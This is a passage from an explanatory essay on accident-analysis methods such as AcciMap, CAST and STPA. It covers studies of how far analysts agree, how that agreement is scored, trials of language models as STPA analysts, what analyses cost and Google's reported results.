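| Approvals for which the pharmacist opens the patient's record | 95% | 40% | 40% |
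| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 25 | 45 |
| Patients known to have been harmed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the hospital has moved the patient's weight onto the main screen, so the pharmacists rarely need to open the record. A manager could not tell the two cases apart by compliance, which declines equally in both, or by injuries, which show no problem in either.

The hospital should also decide in January what result would make it act. Kroll and colleagues describe how some large technology companies do this for reliability. Their managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and they delay new features if it fails more than that. They can overrule the limit, but a written review must follow. The pharmacy could require pharmacists to catch at least 40 planted errors and reduce the queue whenever they catch fewer. If the managers instead lowered the limit to 35 in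 June and 30 in September, each time because the department was busy, the record of those decisions would show drift while it was happening.

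## How far analysts and methods agree

Researchers test methods of accident analysis by giving several analysts the same accident and comparing their results with one another or with an analysis by experts. The imagined pharmacy can test its pharmacists in a similar way, by planting errors when it knows the right answers.

Reliability is the extent to which a method gives the same result when one analyst repeats an analysis or when different analysts study the same case. Validity, in most of these studies, is the extent to which the result agrees with an expert analysis. A method can be reliable without being valid. If every analyst blamed the pharmacist for every wrong dose, they would agree perfectly, but they would miss causes such as a screen that put the patient's weight two clicks away. Two analysts who disagree can't both match the same expert, so a method that is valid for every analyst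 must also be reliable.

### Scoring agreement

Suppose two analysts study a wrong dose in the pharmacy and can choose from 100 possible links between the contributory factors. Each draws 30, and they have 20 in common.

| | Second analyst draws the link | Second analyst does not |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst draws the link | 20 hits | 10 false alarms |
| First analyst does not | 10 misses | 60 correct rejections |

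Terms such as "false alarm" have their ordinary meaning if the second analyst is an expert whose answer counts as correct. If neither analyst is the standard, a "false alarm" is only a link that the first analyst drew and the second did not.

The hit rate is 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 67%, and the false alarm rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or 14%. To use all four counts in one figure, researchers calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient, where H stands for hits, FA for false alarms, M for misses and CR for correct rejections:

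MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √((H + FA) × (H + M) × (CR + FA) × (CR + M))

For the two analysts, this gives (20 × 60 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(30 × 30 × 70 × 70) = 1,100 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.52. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means complete disagreement. By the usual convention, 0.2 is weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong.

The two analysts made the same decision on 80 of the 100 links, which looks like much closer agreement than 0.52, but 60 of those 80 are links that neither of them drew. An analyst who drew no links at all would still have agreed with the second analyst on 70 of the 100.

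### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), by Hulme and colleagues, reports a test in which 30 practitioners analysed the Tempe crash twice, four weeks apart. They used AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches contributory factors to a network of tasks. The researchers trained them in each method, let them practise in groups on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, and gave them an hour per method to analyse the crash alone under exam conditions.

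The researchers supplied the contributory factors, and for CAST and AcciNet they also supplied the finished diagram of the system. The practitioners only had to sort the factors and then link or classify them.

| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors supplied | 37 | 17 | 35 |
| First task | Place each factor on one of eight levels | Attach each factor to one of 14 control or feedback mechanisms | Attach each factor to one of 19 tasks |
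| Second task | Draw links between factors | Classify each factor as a type of control or feedback failure | Classify each factor |
| Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean correlation) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts (median correlation) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Different analysts, hit rate on first task | 57% | 61% | 49% |
| Different analysts, hit rate on second task | 27% | 56% | 44% |

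Agreement was weak to moderate for every method, and none reached the 80% overall hit rate that the researchers had set as acceptable. Agreement between analysts was significantly higher with CAST than with the other two methods. The researchers suggest that practitioners consider CAST, especially if they work alone or in small teams.

The last two rows of the table make that advice less convincing. Analysts agreed about equally well on where to put a factor in AcciMap and in CAST. CAST's advantage came almost entirely from the second task, which was very different in the two methods. Analysts using CAST chose a category from a list for each of 17 factors, while those using AcciMap looked for links among 37 factors, which form 666 possible pairs. CAST may be more reliable, or people may agree more when they choose from a short list.

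The result also rests on only ten experienced participants, whom the researchers compared with one another. The study's 90 comparisons per method count each of the 45 pairs in both directions. Each participant appears in many comparisons, so the 90 provide much less independent evidence than 90 separate tests would.

The low false alarm rates, mostly below 10%, don't show that analysts agree either. With 37 factors and eight levels, an analyst can make 296 possible placements. If two analysts agree on the level of only 20 factors, they produce 20 hits, 17 false alarms, 17 misses and 242 correct rejections. The false alarm rate is then under 7%, although the analysts disagree about nearly half the factors.

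This test did not measure whether analysts could discover the factors, which they have to do first in a real investigation. For instance, they would have to find out that Uber's test division had removed the second person from the car. The researchers accept that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structure or investigated the crash themselves.

Specialists might have done better. Only eight of the 30 rated their own expertise in AcciMap as medium or high, and only two did so for CAST. The figures come from practitioners with about six hours of training, which is probably more than many companies would give an employee asked to analyse an incident.

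The measured agreement between analysts also does little to support the high rating that Stanton and colleagues gave AcciMap when they compared eight methods on criteria that included reliability.

### Agreement with experts and between methods

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same three methods, compared practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis. The methods did about equally well, with weak to moderate correlations, and the researchers concluded that the methods' validity was not satisfactory. An expert analysis is only a stand-in for the truth about an accident, so a practitioner who noticed something the experts had missed would have scored lower for it.

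The same researchers tested three methods for finding risks in advance: STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS (the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System). An analyst using Net-HARMS starts from a network of tasks and considers how each task could go wrong and how that would affect linked tasks. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods and did not differ significantly between them. The study measured whether analysts agreed with themselves and with a reference analysis, so it does not show how closely two teams using STPA would agree.

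None of these tests shows what happens when separate teams also find the factors themselves, but *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) comes closer. It compares four existing studies of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that sank in 2014, two of which used AcciMap and two STAMP. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between the two STAMP studies, by 38% between the two AcciMap studies, and by only 8% between the methods.

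The difference between 65% and 38% is in the same direction as the Tempe test result, but it comes from one pair of studies for each method. The two AcciMap teams might have had different interests, or might have divided the same events into different numbers of factors. If one team lists 10 factors and the other lists the same 10 and 30 more, they share only a quarter of the combined list without disagreeing about anything.

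Filho and colleagues measure validity by the overlap between methods rather than by agreement with an expert. Low overlap need not mean that either method is wrong. For the Tempe crash, an AcciMap might include "supervisors rarely watched the recordings", while a CAST analysis might include "supervisors believed the operator was doing well". A strict count would treat these as two factors, although they describe the same weakness. But the choice of method also affected the analysts' recommendations. The STAMP studies made a wider range, at several levels, while the AcciMap studies concentrated on the system as a whole.

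### Do analysts need to agree?

Some researchers would say that these tests apply the wrong standard. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* itself cautions that AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet are ways of modelling interactions, not instruments for measuring a single variable, and that people in the field hold different views of what counts as knowledge. On this view, two analysts can draw different AcciMaps of the same accident and both can be good, just as two historians can write different but good accounts of a war. The diagram lets colleagues inspect an analyst's judgment, for example by asking for the evidence behind an arrow.

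This is a good reply to disagreement between analysts, because a nurse and an engineer who study the same wrong dose will notice different things, and a hospital that listens to both will learn more. It is a much weaker reply to the finding that analysts disagree with themselves. When the practitioners drew AcciMap links for the second time, they had the same crash, factors and instructions, but their average hit rate against their own first attempt was 36%. Only four of the 30 scored well on the researchers' scale. Some may have improved with practice, but that can hardly explain so large a difference, and many of the links must have been close to arbitrary.

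Pooling several analyses adds false findings as well as real ones, so it helps less than it seems to. Suppose two analysts each list ten dangers at the imagined software company, and six on each list are real. If the lists don't overlap, the combined list has 12 real dangers instead of six, but also eight false ones instead of four. Before a loss, that may be worthwhile, because someone can dismiss a false danger in an hour, while missing a real one could be disastrous. But after an accident, a mistaken causal link could lead a regulator to impose an expensive rule that prevents no accidents.

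Discussion within a team might remove the weakest items, but separate teams can still disagree. In a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, three independent teams drew AcciMaps of the same case with 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed better on factors close to the work than on organisational ones, which is a problem for methods whose main purpose is to bring the organisation into the analysis.

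Being able to inspect a diagram also helps only if somebody does. An organisation that relies on such inspection should have a second analyst challenge the diagram before managers act on it, and should record which arrows remain after the challenge.

### Language models as analysts

An analyst using STPA may have to write 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios for a system with only five components and 20 control actions, according to Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They therefore tried giving part of the work to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They supplied losses, hazards and a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, all from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the results.

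| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios is too high. The hazards supplied to the model included some from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, but they seem of little use to an engineer designing wheel brakes. If those 22 are counted as not useful, 27 of the 50 scenarios were useful, or 54%. That is close to the results of two earlier studies cited by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, in which about half the output or less was correct.

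The scores also don't measure what the model left out, so a list of 50 correct entries could still omit the most important one. The researchers acknowledge that the example may have been in GPT-4o's training data, since the handbook is public.

In a second task, the model had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses. Judged against the expert analysis in the handbook, it was right on 75% to 100% of the 75 pairs, depending on the system. It found every link in the handbook and added others. At least one addition looks correct, because the handbook does not link exposing a bystander to radiation with physical injury to a patient or bystander, though it clearly should.

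*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* shows how cheaply a model can generate material, using the example of an app that recommends walking trails. With GPT-4o's help, the researchers listed 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The model could analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. One useful result was that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. Others had almost no content, such as a lack of customisation that leads to a lack of personalisation. An engineer who spent one minute on each hazard would need more than 19 hours to review the full list, so most of the work shifts from writing hazards to judging them.

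Language models have had more trouble with the structure of an accident than with the text. Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, used ChatGPT 3.5 to apply CAST and AcciMap to a 1990 British Airways flight on which a cockpit windscreen blew out. ChatGPT wrote safety constraints that the researchers accepted unchanged. But its first control structure covered only the maintenance technicians and their procedures, and a later one placed air traffic control under the flight crew. It also gave a different part number from the one in the official report, and its AcciMap diagrams were inadequate even after feedback. The investigation had finished decades earlier, so the study did not test whether ChatGPT could find an unknown cause.

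ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4o are both old models by now, and their error rates are a poor guide to current ones. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, worked with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. They list faults that anyone using such a tool should expect:

- It cites a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist.
- It writes a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".
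- It gives a confident answer from one model with no second opinion.
- It leaves no record of which instructions and which version of the model produced a result.

Their own tool creates a blank entry for each control action under each of STPA's four categories, and the model has to fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a category, but not from leaving a controller out of the diagram, since the tool would then create no entries for that controller. The tool also gives the model rules, such as not to invent evidence. On a set of adversarial tests, these rules raised the mean score for safe behaviour from 1.03 to 1.85, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference. The score measures the tool's conduct, not how many real hazards it finds.

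Tetteh and colleagues also had trouble deciding when two analyses agree. Their first comparison of different models reported 100% disagreement because the models used different names for the same controllers. They then compared the words in each entry, but a comparison by meaning still found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches for most kinds of entry. Studies of human analysts have the same difficulty whenever the analysts write their own factors, as they did for the Sewol. Supplying the factors, as in the Tempe test, avoids this difficulty but doesn't test whether analysts can find the factors themselves.

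All these researchers want a person to check the model's work. That person is like the pharmacist who sees the AI's dose before working one out. An engineer who reads 50 plausible entries may find it hard to think of one the model missed. It would probably be safer for the engineer to write a short list before seeing the model's and then compare the two, though none of these studies tested that.

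### What an analysis costs

Few published figures show how long an analysis takes, and people count the hours differently. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, report that an STPA of a Google Maps system for road closures took 26 hours of software engineers' time. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selected training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which comes to roughly 50 hours across the three of them. Two Google engineers wrote in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that analysing some of the company's most complex systems took "engineer-weeks".

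These are modest amounts for a system that could kill someone or fail in front of millions of users. Klein and colleagues compared their 26 hours with the months it would have taken to repair the same flaws after launch. If a late repair took one engineer three months, or about 480 hours, finding one such flaw in every 18 systems would save slightly more time than the analyses took. This assumes that ordinary reviews and tests would not have found the flaw in time.

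The figures also leave out the effort of learning the method. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that Google's instructors found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in two days. A three-day workshop on the whole method filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most who attended enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. Google responded with short tutorials and recorded lessons with homework, hoping employees would do the early steps themselves before an expert joined them. A hospital or a benefits office, with far fewer engineers and no resident expert, could expect more trouble.

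### Whether the analyses prevent losses

Google has published more about its results than most organisations. It first used STPA in 2020, and two engineers carried out the analysis in its published pilot. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) report in *STPA for Software Workshop* that by March 2026 one Google engineer had applied STPA and CAST to dozens of critical internal systems over five years. According to the USENIX article, the company's analyses had found hundreds of scenarios, which engineers fixed before they caused an outage.

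The road closure system is the clearest example. Outside organisations send Google lists of closed roads. In the original design, a program compared each new list with the previous one and sent only the differences to Google Maps. Suppose 25th Street appears on Tuesday's list, but the instruction to close it never takes effect on the map. On Wednesday, the street is on both lists, so the program finds no difference and never resends the instruction, and drivers continue to see an open road. The design worked only if the map matched the previous list, and nothing checked that it did. The engineers found the flaw in the design document and added feedback from the map.

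Klein and colleagues say the resulting incident "never happened" because they used STPA. The flaw was real, and it is easy to see how it would have misled drivers. But STPA may not have been needed to find it, since a careful reviewer might have asked what happens when an update fails.

The USENIX article relies on a 2021 outage at Google. A program there automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that seemed to use less than its share. It received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and scheduled a cut. The program's designers had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but no warning reached anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage. STPA's questions about feedback fit this case extremely well, but the article was written after the outcome was known, so the case illustrates the method and does not test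 it. According to the article, STPA has since helped Google anticipate similar problems in many other systems.

All of this comes from people who use or teach the method at Google, mostly in talks and articles meant to encourage others. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein claims that it prevented major incidents and saved "countless engineering hours", but without a figure, the claimed time saving is weak evidence. None of these accounts compares the analysed systems with similar ones that went without STPA, or describes an analysis that found nothing worth fixing. Google is also adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software (Google, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*), so its results may not apply to the handbook version.

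Counting accidents would be a slow way to find out whether STPA reduces them. Suppose 2% of a company's systems have a serious outage each year and STPA halves that rate. The company would expect one outage a year among 100 systems analysed with STPA and two among 100 systems analysed without it, and chance alone could easily produce or hide such a difference. A hospital would need even longer to detect a change in a rare type of death.

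A company could learn more quickly from its old design documents. It could take the original designs of some systems that later failed and some that did not, and give them to engineers who don't know the history. One group would use STPA and another would spend the same number of hours on an ordinary review. The company could then count how many of the real causes each group found, and how many of each group's warnings were about things that never went wrong.
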